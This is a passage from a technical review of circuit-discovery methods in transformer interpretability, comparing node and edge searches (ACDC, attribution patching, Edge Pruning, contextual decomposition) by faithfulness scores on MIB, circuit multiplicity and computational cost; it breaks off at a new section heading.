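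Ablating u leaves y at 2, so the zero is accurate. A node circuit without u reproduces the output exactly, but it doesn't show that u produces everything v contributes. The duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit are a real example. They help through one input of the S-inhibition heads and hurt through another, so a single node score can measure only the net effect.

Edge scores can be misleading in the opposite way. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges. If each edge scores 0.01, the head's total is 4.09, which could put it among the most important nodes, but none of its edges would stand out. An edge search could also miss an effect that changes sign between prompts, because positive and negative scores cancel when averaged. Arad and colleagues describe an entry in their competition that recalculated the scores on resampled training data and dropped edges whose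 sign was unstable.

Unlike attribution scores, the exact effects of ablation don't generally add up. We can see this by comparing two networks in which c and d both copy u. The "edge" columns give the value for u→c, which equals the value for u→d.

| | y = c × d: edge | y = c × d: node u | y = c + d − cd: edge | y = c + d − cd: node u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact drop in y when ablated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
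| Attribution score | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first network, both edges are necessary, so ablating either one does as much damage as ablating u. The exact edge effects add up to 2, but the node effect is 1. In the second, each edge can replace the other, so the exact edge effects add up to 0. Both kinds of attribution score satisfy the sum rule, but only integrated gradients matches the exact effect of node u. (The table assumes a very large number of blends. With five, node u would score 1.2 in the first network and 0.8 in the second.) Integrated gradients still gives each edge a score of 0.5, when the exact effect is 1 in the first network and 0 in the second, because it divides a joint effect between the edges.

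Exact ablation of each edge is therefore an imperfect standard for judging an edge search. Hanna and colleagues built their own reference circuits from exact edge effects, and they warn that scoring edges independently may be less accurate than a search such as ACDC.

### Learned masks

A mask search optimizes over all the items together. Subnetwork Probing, which Conmy and colleagues compared with ACDC, uses gradient descent to learn one mask for each node. The masks are trained to ablate as many nodes as possible while keeping the KL divergence from the full model small. With one mask per head and MLP layer, GPT-2 small needs 156 masks.

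Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar and colleagues, learns a mask m(u→v) between 0 and 1 for every edge, or 32,491 in the same graph. During training,

input to v = sum over earlier nodes u of m(u→v) z(u) + (1 − m(u→v)) z′(u).

The search works as follows:

1. Freeze the model's weights, so that only the masks can change.
2. Draw each mask at random from a distribution that training can shift towards 0 or 1. The distribution first covers the range from −0.1 to 1.1, and values outside 0 to 1 are cut off at the ends, so many masks are exactly 0 or 1.
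3. Run the model with these masks and calculate the KL divergence from the full model, plus a penalty for missing the current target for the share of edges removed.
4. Adjust the distributions by gradient descent, and raise the target gradually from zero.
5. At the end, round each mask to 0 or 1.

To reach very small circuits, this edge search also multiplies each edge's mask by a mask for the node the edge leaves, so it can remove a whole node at once.

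Masks on edges need more memory than masks on nodes. With a node mask, all later components receive the same blend of u's original and ablated outputs, so the model can add this blend to the residual stream as usual. With edge masks, the blend can differ for each later component. Each component therefore needs its own sum, and Edge Pruning has to store all earlier outputs separately. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 GPUs to run Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B.

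This table shows how much work each search takes in GPT-2 small. The first row doesn't count the runs that store the original and corrupted activations.

| Search | Over nodes | Over edges |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation, one item at a time | 156 forward passes | 32,491 forward passes |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward passes, 1 backward | The same |
| Integrated gradients with 5 blended inputs | About 5 times as much | The same |
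| Learned masks | 156 masks | 32,491 masks, plus any node masks |

The number of passes in a mask search depends on how long the researcher trains the masks, not directly on the number of masks. Bhaskar and colleagues compared three edge searches on IOI, all set to remove about 96.6% of the edges. They kept the number of training steps for Edge Pruning fixed as they added examples.

| Method | 200 examples: time | KL divergence | 100,000 examples: time | KL divergence |
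|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a KL divergence of 0.69. Edge attribution patching was by far the fastest method on the small dataset, but its circuits were much worse than chance by this measure, and more data didn't improve them.

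Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, combined the two approaches by using attribution scores computed with integrated gradients to set the starting values of Edge Pruning's masks. They ranked the edges within each layer so that those with larger scores were more likely to start inside the circuit, then trained the masks for 1,000 steps. A trained mask shows how important an edge is but not whether it helps or hurts, so they took the sign from either the original attribution score or the gradient with respect to the mask.

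### Early comparisons

The first prominent comparison of node and edge searches was unfair to node searches. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC against Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Scoring, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each node. They turned the node scores into edge circuits by keeping every edge between two important nodes.

Miller and colleagues point out that this may make it impossible to put the edges in the right order. In the earlier network with sources a and b and later nodes c and d, suppose the correct edges are a→c and b→d, and the wrong ones are a→d and b→c. As a search lowers its threshold, an edge enters the circuit once both of its nodes have entered, so the lower of the two node scores determines its rank. Each node belongs to one correct edge, so whichever node has the lowest score, or ties for it, its correct edge can't rank above either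 of the wrong ones, however accurate the scores are.

Bhaskar and colleagues left other pruning methods out of their experiments because Conmy and colleagues had found that those methods performed much worse than ACDC. Some of that difference may have come from the conversion.

Miller and colleagues repeated the comparison on two tiny compiled transformers whose correct circuits were known. One, described earlier, reports the proportion of "x" characters, and the other reverses a list. They changed Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Scoring to work on edges directly, and they counted an edge as correct only if it mattered under the kind of ablation the searches used. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

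In an appendix, they compare the node and edge versions of all three methods on these models. They plot the share of correct edges found against the share of wrong edges included, but give no summary figures. Since the edge versions are perfect, the node versions could at best equal them. These models have only two or three layers and follow a known program exactly, so the comparison is weak evidence about trained language models. Edge Pruning also recovered both compiled circuits, but it was tested with zero ablation, which requires a different set of edges for the first program.

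### Results on MIB

MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, is the broadest comparison so far. It tests attribution scores on nodes and edges in GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset.

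The table shows CMD, the area between the faithfulness curve and 100%, so lower values are better. "IG" means integrated gradients, which here uses blended embeddings for edges.

| Task and model | Random | Node | Node, IG | Edge | Edge, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
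| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| ARC (easy), Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC (easy), Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
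| ARC (challenge), Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Edge attribution beats node attribution in every row, with or without integrated gradients. The results on a second, private test set are similar.

However, the "node" scores here are for individual neurons, not for whole heads or MLP layers. Mueller and colleagues scored neurons because one whole component would exceed the smallest size limits and leave the circuit empty. A neuron circuit can keep part of a head's output but has to send that part to all the components that read it, while an edge circuit can choose which components receive the output but has to send them all of it. The comparison is therefore between two ways of dividing a component's effect, and doesn't show how a search over whole components would have performed.

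MIB also includes a six-layer transformer trained to do IOI using a known circuit. The score is the area under a curve like those of Miller and colleagues, and it is 1 if every correct edge ranks above every wrong one. Node attribution scored 0.30, edge attribution 0.73 and a random ranking 0.44. With integrated gradients, the node score rose to 0.62, close to the edge score of 0.71. This test favours edge methods because a node method can't rank one outgoing edge of a neuron above another. But exact ablation of each edge scored only 0.28, so scoring edges individually doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

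Node methods do better on CPR, which gives higher scores to circuits that exceed the full model's performance. On the multiple-choice task with Llama-3.1, node attribution scored 1.69, or 1.87 with integrated gradients, while the best edge method scored 1.05. Node attribution with integrated gradients also came first on this task with Gemma-2, by 1.71 to 1.64. The task's public test set has only 50 questions, but the Llama-3.1 result was almost identical on the private set.

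These node circuits are good at the task but do not match the model. If the average faithfulness across sizes is 187%, the average distance from 100% is at least 87 percentage points. MIB avoids this problem by building separate circuits for its CMD results.

Arad and colleagues ran a competition on MIB in 2025, but all eight submitted methods searched for edges or paths, so it adds no evidence on nodes. For Llama-3.1 on multiple choice, the best submitted CPR was 1.22, still well below the node result. The strongest entry on CPR was an ensemble from Mondorf and colleagues that averaged three kinds of edge attribution score with their trained masks. It averaged 1.83 on three combinations of task and model, compared with 1.59 for edge attribution with integrated gradients. Its average CMD was 0.03, which left little room for improvement.

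In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* added results for RelP, an attribution method that needs only one backward pass. RelP treats some of the nonlinear parts of the model as constants when it calculates gradients. On Llama-3.1, its average CMD over five tasks was 0.08, the same as plain edge attribution. Node attribution had an average of 0.45, or 0.41 with integrated gradients. The paper reports only the best version of RelP and describes it as edge-based, so we can't tell whether the method would also improve a node search.

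RelP also illustrates that a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee correct routing. It treats attention weights as constants, so no gradient reaches a head's queries or keys. As described, it would give every edge into those inputs a score of zero, including the edges through which the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers.

### Whether node circuits lose because they cost more edges

Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor node results to circuit size, since MIB counts all of a node's outgoing edges towards it. Testing this explanation requires knowing which circuit sizes determine the score. MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes and joins the results with straight lines, so each size counts in proportion to its distance from its neighbours. We calculated the following weights.

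| Share of edges kept | Weight in the score |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% together | 1.4% |
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 25% |

As a check, circuits that recover nothing until they contain the whole model would have a CMD of 0.75 with these weights, about the same as random circuits.

The smallest circuits have little effect on CMD. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything with 5% or more would have a CMD of about 0.03, the same as edge attribution on IOI in GPT-2 small. This may partly explain why edge attribution does so well on MIB but had a KL divergence of 3.47 in the experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, where circuits kept 3.4% of the edges. The two tests also used different prompts and measures.

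The extra edges that come with each node must matter even in large circuits if they explain the scores of node-level methods. Node attribution has a CMD of 0.38 on IOI in GPT-2 small. If faithfulness stays between 0 and 100%, circuits with up to 10% of the edges can together contribute at most 0.15. At least 0.23 must then come from the circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges, so their faithfulness would have to be at least 38 percentage points below 100% on average.

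The penalty for searching over whole components could be that large. The 26 IOI heads and all 12 MLP layers have 20.1% of the edges by MIB's rule, just over the limit for the 20% circuit. If a search found only this circuit, with the published 87% faithfulness, it would score zero at every size below 50% and have a CMD of about 0.40. This is close to the actual 0.38, although the 87% comes from a test with a different ablation and a slightly different definition of faithfulness.

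But MIB's circuits consist of neurons, which can fit under much smaller limits, and several other results also suggest that cost isn't the whole explanation:

- Integrated gradients lowers the node score from 0.38 to 0.27 without changing what a neuron costs. At least this part of the gap comes from how well the search ranks neurons.
- On ARC with Llama-3.1, node attribution has a CMD of 0.69. Even if all circuits up to 20% of the edges recovered nothing, the circuit with half the edges would have to miss the model's behaviour by about 85 percentage points. It seems unlikely that no choice of neurons at that size could do better.
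- Some edge searches also do badly. Edge attribution scores 0.29 on IOI in GPT-2 small when its scores come from mean ablation, and exact edge ablation scores 0.49 on IOI in Qwen-2.5, worse than either node method. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact ablation because it is so slow, which may account for some of this.

The counting rule probably accounts for another part of the gap between node and edge results. Suppose a search over whole components recovers nothing when it keeps less than 38% of the nodes, and everything when it keeps more. The CMD is about 0.38 if all outgoing edges are counted. If only induced edges are counted, a circuit with 38% of the nodes has about 14% of the edges, so the CMD falls to about 0.14. This is still worse than the edge result of 0.03, but the gap is much smaller. Counting only induced edges would lower the CMD of neuron circuits less if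 they keep a few neurons in most components, because then few of their edges lead to components outside the circuit.

Mueller and colleagues' appendix on these experiments reports overall scores but not faithfulness at each circuit size, which would show the sizes at which the node circuits fail. A direct test would rank nodes by the sum of the absolute values of their edge scores. Edge scores of opposite sign would then no longer cancel, but each node would still add as much to the circuit's size as before, so any improvement would have to come from a better ranking.

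## Whether the edges a search finds are the only ones that work

An edge circuit specifies routing that a node circuit leaves open, but this extra detail could be arbitrary. A search normally returns one set of edges, and other sets might have passed the same test. We can state the objection as an argument:

1. Many different sets of edges, often over the same nodes, pass the test that a search uses.
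2. Passing that test is the only evidence for the set the search returned.
3. Therefore, the evidence doesn't establish those particular edges.

The second premise is true of most automated searches, but not of every circuit. Wang and colleagues used path patching and found direct evidence that GPT-2 small uses the route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries. That evidence holds even if another circuit could do the task without this route. The argument therefore weakens the claim that a set of edges is the only mechanism more than it weakens the claim that one connection matters.

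### Every circuit in a small network

In a small enough network, we can check whether a circuit is the only one that works by testing every circuit. In one experiment, a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Several sets of neurons gave the right answer on all four possible inputs, and within each set, several different selections of edges did too. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow them to one, because some of these circuits had the same number of edges in different arrangements.

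Four inputs are a weak test, so the experiment also tested the circuits on noisy inputs and on much larger ones. The two tests sometimes ranked circuits differently. In a network trained without noise, one circuit performed better on noisy inputs and another on large ones. But the comparison used only the variant with the most edges for each set of neurons, so it doesn't show whether harder inputs would distinguish between variants that have the same neurons but different edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite similar work by Méloux and colleagues, who also listed every candidate circuit in small networks and found many valid ones.

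### Searching for a second circuit

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* deliberately looks for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. Its main search method, DiscoGP, learns a mask for each edge. The loss rewards circuits that are accurate and small, and whose removal stops the model from doing the task. After finding a circuit R, the researchers search again with an additional penalty:

overlap penalty = (sum over edges e in R of the probability of keeping e) / (number of edges in the model).

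Overlap here is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, also called the Jaccard index. Ablation replaces values with zeros, and an answer counts as correct if the model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name.

On IOI, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both with 100% accuracy. They shared only 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other datasets, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

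Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. The IOI circuits shared twice as many, even though the search penalised sharing, but the researchers describe this overlap as close to chance. Without the penalty, the IOI circuits from two searches with different random seeds overlapped by 18.5%.

In 20 such searches, only 20 edges appeared in every circuit, while 6,560 appeared in at least one. The researchers conclude that the circuits don't converge on a common core. But requiring an edge to appear in all 20 circuits is very strict. Even three random circuits of this size would share less than one edge on average, and 20 would cover about 15,000. The searches therefore find some edges far more often than chance would, although most of the edges they find appear in some circuits but not others.

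Another circuit, with just three edges, was 86.7% accurate on IOI. The edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This is surprising because head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to and works against the correct answer in the full model. The likely explanation is that its queries and keys receive only zeros in this circuit, so it attends equally to every position. Because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, the head lowers the logit of "John" more. If this explanation is right, some circuits pass the test by doing something the model doesn't do, and the number of passing circuits partly reflects how easy the test is.

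The paper also argues mathematically that alternative circuits must exist:

1. Assume that each kept part adds a fixed amount to the output, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its parts' effects.
2. Divide the possible outputs into a finite number of narrow bins.
3. If there are more circuits than bins, two circuits must share a bin and have nearly the same output. If there are enough circuits per bin, two of them will also have little overlap.
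4. If the model prefers its answer by a wide enough margin, small differences in output won't change the answer.

The proof is much weaker evidence than the experiments. It shows that two circuits in the same bin agree with each other, but has to assume separately that they agree with the full model. It also gives each head and MLP layer a single mask that removes its output everywhere, so it is about node circuits. GPT-2 small has 156 such masks and therefore at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Even if a test distinguished only two levels of output per prompt, 156 prompts would create 2¹⁵⁶ bins, and the argument would no longer guarantee that two circuits share a bin.

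### Backup paths

One reason for multiple circuits is that a model may have two routes that each do the same job. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains this by comparing the connections into a node to logic gates. Suppose nodes a₁ and a₂ both feed into b, which determines the output. Both a₁ and a₂ are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

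| How b combines its inputs | Ablating one edge on the original prompt | Restoring one edge on the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| AND: needs both | b falls from 1 to 0 | b stays at 0 |
| OR: needs either | b stays at 1 | b rises from 0 to 1 |
| ADDER: adds them | b falls from 2 to 1 | b rises from 0 to 1 |

With an OR gate, ACDC drops whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other, as in the earlier network with y = c + d − cd. Edge Pruning also tends to keep only one edge, because the second adds to the circuit's size without improving its output. Ten such independent gates would allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally small circuits.

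In this example, dropping an edge also drops its sender, so the two circuits have different nodes. If a₁ and a₂ each had another connection that the task needed, both circuits would include both nodes and differ only in their edges.

Most searches ablate edges on the original prompt, which can miss part of an OR gate. Restoring edges on the corrupted prompt finds both OR edges but can miss part of an AND gate. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and classify edges that only the first finds as AND, edges that only the second finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the OR gates mostly combined edges from components with the same role, as we would expect of backups.

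Combining the two searches also made circuits more consistent across random seeds. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, the average number of edges on which two circuits disagreed fell by about 90 for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for attribution patching. The paper gives only these reductions, not the original number of disagreements. Since two circuits of this size can disagree on up to 2,000 edges, backup paths may explain only a small part of the variation.

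*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that backups can't explain its results, because its alternative circuits are already active when the model runs normally. But the paper tested each circuit in isolation, which doesn't show that the circuits are active in a normal run. Removing the first IOI circuit from the model gives better evidence for the paper's view. The rest of the network still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, yet its accuracy was only 46%, about the same as guessing. A fully independent backup would have kept working. Both circuits may depend on the 96 edges they share, or the other remaining edges may interfere.

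### Whether stricter tests leave only one set

One reply to the objection is that a stricter test would rule out most alternatives, and the evidence partly supports this. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* ran Edge Pruning with two losses, one rewarding only correct answers and the other rewarding a match to the model's probabilities for every token.

| Task | Loss | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Lowest overlap between two circuits |
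|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Correct answers | 320 | 35 | 6.4% |
| IOI | All probabilities | 499 | 226 | 34.0% |
| Docstring | Correct answers | 1,749 | 329 | 10.9% |
| Docstring | All probabilities | 3,428 | 1,570 | 34.4% |

Matching all the probabilities made the circuits much more alike, but they could still differ substantially. Their similarity also depended on the type of ablation. When the researchers changed only the order in which ACDC tested heads within a layer, about half of an average IOI circuit appeared in every run if the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, compared with about 14% if they were zeros.

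Another test is to ablate the circuit itself and check that the model fails. DiscoGP already trains its circuits to pass this test, and they still differ widely. The AND gate suggests why. Cutting either edge is enough to stop b, so there are several ways to break the same computation. Chen and colleagues show that a minimal circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate to reproduce the output, and only one from each AND gate to break the model when removed. To pass both tests fully, it needs every edge of every gate. In a network built entirely from such gates, only one circuit would then pass both tests, but a trained model may not be that simple.

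Testing on a wider range of prompts can also rule out some alternative circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found no accurate circuits for IOI as a whole after excluding the edges of its three-edge circuit, but it did find them for each order of the names separately. However, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) recommends searching separately for each sentence template, because different templates activate different circuits and a circuit found on mixed prompts may combine several mechanisms.

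Circuits with similar average scores may also succeed on different prompts. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices in the search for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, including the ablation, the measure and the random seed. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, and pairs of circuits agreed on which prompts they got right barely more often than by chance.

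A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest were right about half the time, so these results don't show that thousands of different circuits work equally well. Differences in size also limit overlap, since a circuit with 10 edges can share at most 0.1% of the combined edges with one that has 10,000. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed, chose settings that produced working circuits, and reached the opposite conclusion about behaviour. Their circuits for the copying task had different edges but worked about equally well on one another's prompts. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that had learned two separate rules.

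### Reporting the edges that recur

Researchers can also run a search several times and report the recurring edges separately. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) did something similar with 330 Greater-Than circuits, found in GPT-2 small with varying settings. It reports that only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits and 7 in more than 80%. The search therefore consistently excluded most edges, but the ones it kept varied widely from circuit to circuit.

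The edges that appear in every run may not form a working circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the edges common to all five of their sets of prompts often performed badly under edge ablation, but the edges common to most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. OR gates could explain this. If some runs keep a₁→b and others keep a₂→b, neither edge appears in every run, so keeping only the edges common to all runs loses both. If the number of runs is odd and each run keeps exactly one of the two edges, keeping the edges found in most runs preserves exactly one.

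Even if a search keeps finding the same edge, other edges may work too. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 97.3% between circuits found with different seeds in vision models. But a search can be consistent because it always breaks ties in the same way, as ACDC does when it tests heads in a fixed order.

### Whether node sets are more stable

Two circuits' node sets usually overlap more than their edge sets. *CircuitSteer* (2026), for example, compares two circuits from different samples of the data. Its nodes are features, which are learned directions in a model's activations.

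| Comparison | Node overlap | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, IOI, with overlap penalty | 64.2% | 4.1% |
| *CircuitSteer*, toxicity | 86.1% | 76.5% |
| *CircuitSteer*, sycophancy | 62.2% | 57.9% |

The first row exaggerates the difference between node and edge overlap. The two IOI circuits contain 68% and 73% of the nodes, so random node sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%. The search also penalised shared edges but not shared nodes. In *CircuitSteer*, where neither problem applies, the difference is much smaller, though its node figures are averages over layers.

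Grouping edges by component can by itself raise the measured overlap between sets of edges. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* sampled edges at random, grouped them by head and found an average overlap of 25% between the resulting sets of heads. The observed overlap was 67%, so grouping could explain some of the agreement but not all of it.

IOI circuits can differ even in which part of the model they mostly occupy. Mahale classified each circuit by whether most of it lay in the early, middle or late layers, and 27% of pairs with the same number of edges fell into different classes. With node circuits, researchers don't have to choose between different connections among the same components, but they still have to check whether another set of components would work just as well.

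## When a node-level search is good enough

Some searches run much faster on nodes than on edges, but whether a node-level result is good enough depends on what the researcher needs it for. The researcher may want only to know which components matter, to narrow the candidates for a later edge search, or to report the node circuit in place of an edge circuit.

### What each use requires

A node-level search is good enough for identifying the components that matter if no important node has outgoing edges whose effects cancel. A node's attribution score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, so a node with strong edges can still score near zero if some of those edges have positive scores and others negative. The same condition applies to searches that ablate nodes or learn masks for them. For example, in the network with y = v + w, v = 3u and w = 2t − 3u, ablating u doesn't change the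 output, so any search for the smallest node circuit will drop u.

A node-level search is good enough to narrow down an edge-level search if it keeps every node in the circuit. The edge search then considers only edges between the kept nodes, so it can't restore a missing one. A superfluous node does much less harm, because the edge search can still remove its edges. Researchers should therefore set a lenient threshold for the node search.

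Testing that S is a faithful node circuit before the edge search ensures that the search has at least one solution, because the induced edges of S then form a faithful edge circuit. But that solution may not be the one the researcher wants. In the network above, no edge search inside the node circuit that omits u can reveal what u does. Backups cause the same problem. If y = c + d − cd and the node search drops c, the circuit still works, but the edge search will never find the route through c.

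A node circuit can replace an edge circuit if few of its induced edges are superfluous. The superfluous share is 1 − C/I, where I is the number of induced edges and C is the number that remain after removing as many as possible without a significant loss of faithfulness. A node search can't measure this share because it doesn't remove edges individually, so the researcher has to ablate at least some of the induced edges to measure it.

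### A check for opposing edges

A simple ratio shows whether a node's score hides opposing edges. If the edges leaving node u have attribution scores s₁, s₂, …, sₖ, then

r(u) = |s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ| / (|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |sₖ|).

The ratio r is the size of the node's own score divided by the total strength of its edges. It is 1 if all the edges push the output the same way, in which case the node score is safe to use, and 0 if they cancel exactly. The share of the total strength that pushes in the weaker direction is (1 − r)/2, so a ratio of 0.9 means that 5% of the strength opposes the rest. We derived this check from the sum rule for attribution scores; it doesn't come from a published study.

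Here is the check on the earlier network, where v = 3u, w = 2t − u and y = v + w. The last row uses the variant of w.

| Node | Scores of outgoing edges | Node score | Total strength | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | +3, −1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| t | +2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| v | +3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| w | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u, if w = 2t − 3u | +3, −3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

In the original network, u and t have the same node score, although u's edges have twice the total strength of t's. A search that ranks nodes by score would treat them alike.

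The denominator, a node's total strength, can also narrow a later edge search. If that search will keep only edges with an absolute score of at least 0.1, the researcher can safely drop any node with a total strength below 0.1, because it can't have such an edge. A low node score doesn't justify dropping a node whose total strength is high.

The check has several blind spots:

- It inherits the errors of attribution scores. In the earlier network with y = c + d − cd, the ratio for u is undefined with plain attribution scores and 1 with integrated gradients.
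- It misses opposing effects on the same attention head unless the graph separates the head's query, key and value inputs.
- Effects that change sign between prompts cancel in averaged scores, so it is better to calculate the ratio for each prompt.
- Cancellation further along also affects earlier nodes. If v has outgoing edges that score +3 and −3, the gradient at its input is zero, and so is the score of every edge into v. A low ratio at v is therefore a reason to distrust the scores of the nodes that feed it.

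Scoring edges by attribution takes no extra passes, so a researcher using attribution gains little by stopping at node scores. The check is more useful before a node search that ablates components one at a time or trains masks.

### Naming the heads that matter

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, provide some of the best evidence that a node search can name the right heads. Their method needs no gradients or training:

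1. Split a head's output into its average over a reference set and its deviation from that average.
2. Carry the two parts forward through the later components, using fixed rules to divide each component's output between them. For example, the part of an attention score that comes from the deviation in both the query and the key stays with the deviation, and the rest goes to the other part.
3. Score the head by how much of its deviation reaches a target. The first target is the model's output.
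4. Add the highest-scoring heads to the circuit, make them the new targets, and repeat. Along the way, remove any head whose removal improves the circuit.

When the targets are other heads, the score is the size of the deviation divided by the size of the rest, summed over all targets. Sizes are never negative, so if a head helps through one target and hurts through another, both effects add to its score, as in the denominator of our ratio. The researchers say this also makes it easy to find heads that work against the correct answer, such as the negative name movers, but the score doesn't show whether a head helps or hurts.

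Contextual decomposition, ACDC and edge attribution patching were compared on how well they recovered the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand for IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion. Each method was scored by the area under a curve that plots correct heads found against wrong heads included, where 1 is perfect. Contextual decomposition averaged 0.97 and took seconds, while ACDC often took hours and did no better on any task. Edge attribution patching was about as fast as contextual decomposition but slightly less accurate on IOI and Greater-Than.

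This comparison favours node methods in two ways. First, the reference is a list of heads, so a search gets no credit for finding the right connections, and Hsu and colleagues ran ACDC and attribution patching on nodes to make them comparable. Second, they measured faithfulness by ablating the heads outside the circuit, which leaves all connections among the kept heads intact. On this test, contextual decomposition needed fewer heads than attribution patching to match the full model, although the hand-found circuits did better than either method at the same size. The results support using contextual decomposition to identify heads, but they don't show how those heads are connected. The researchers also note that their algorithm doesn't distinguish a head's direct effect on a later head from its indirect effects.

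They also describe their circuits as "80% more faithful" than random ones. This is misleading because the test is whether a circuit beats at least 80% of random circuits, not by how much.

A node search also seems to pick heads consistently in a larger model. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* applied learned node masks to Llama-3.2-1B on IOI and kept 58 of its 512 heads, mostly in the later layers. The selection was highly consistent across five random seeds.

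The researchers' next step, assigning roles to these heads, is less convincing. They looked at where each head attended and how it directly changed the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. They call some heads "S-inhibitors" because these heads attend to the repeated name and directly lower the logit difference. But a head that suppressed the repeated name would raise the difference. Even with the right sign, a measure of direct effects couldn't identify heads like the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which act through the queries of other heads.

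### What a node search costs

The same paper compares running costs on GPT-2 small.

| Method | Time | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Node masks | 350 s | 6.3 GB |
| Edge attribution patching | 21 s | 72.8 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 33.4 GB |
| DiscoGP | 2,926 s | 17.6 GB |

The node search used about an eighth of the time and a fifth of the memory that Edge Pruning did, even though it trained more masks. It trained 55,465, most of them for single neurons, while Edge Pruning has 32,491 edge masks in this model.

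Edge Pruning uses more memory mainly because it has to keep a list of all earlier outputs rather than a single residual stream. By the end of GPT-2 small, this list has 157 vectors per token instead of one.

Bhaskar and colleagues trained on batches of 32 prompts, each padded to 64 tokens. We calculate that the lists for the original and corrupted runs would take about 2 GB in 32-bit numbers, compared with 13 MB for two ordinary residual streams. The blends for the 445 separate inputs to heads, MLP layers and the output would take another 2.8 GB. Training adds further copies because calculating gradients requires many intermediate values.

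Attribution patching used so much memory because the researchers loaded the whole dataset as one batch, so smaller batches should reduce it. The times for attribution patching and Edge Pruning match, to the second, those that Bhaskar and colleagues published for an H100 processor, which suggests that they come from that paper. The node experiments generally ran on an A100, an older and slower processor, so the comparison may understate the node method's speed advantage. But the researchers used preliminary runs to choose the strength of the size penalty for each task, and the 350 seconds probably don't include those runs.

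The difference in memory matters most for large models. The node search ran on Llama-3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU. Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, which is less than twice as large, took 32 GPUs with 80 GB each and about 35 hours per run.

Narrowing the search to selected nodes also makes exact ablation practical. Scoring the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small takes 156 forward passes. If a researcher then kept the 26 IOI heads and all 12 MLP layers, ablating each of the 1,770 induced edges would bring the total to 1,926 passes, about a seventeenth of the 32,491 needed to ablate every edge.

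### Pruning edges after nodes

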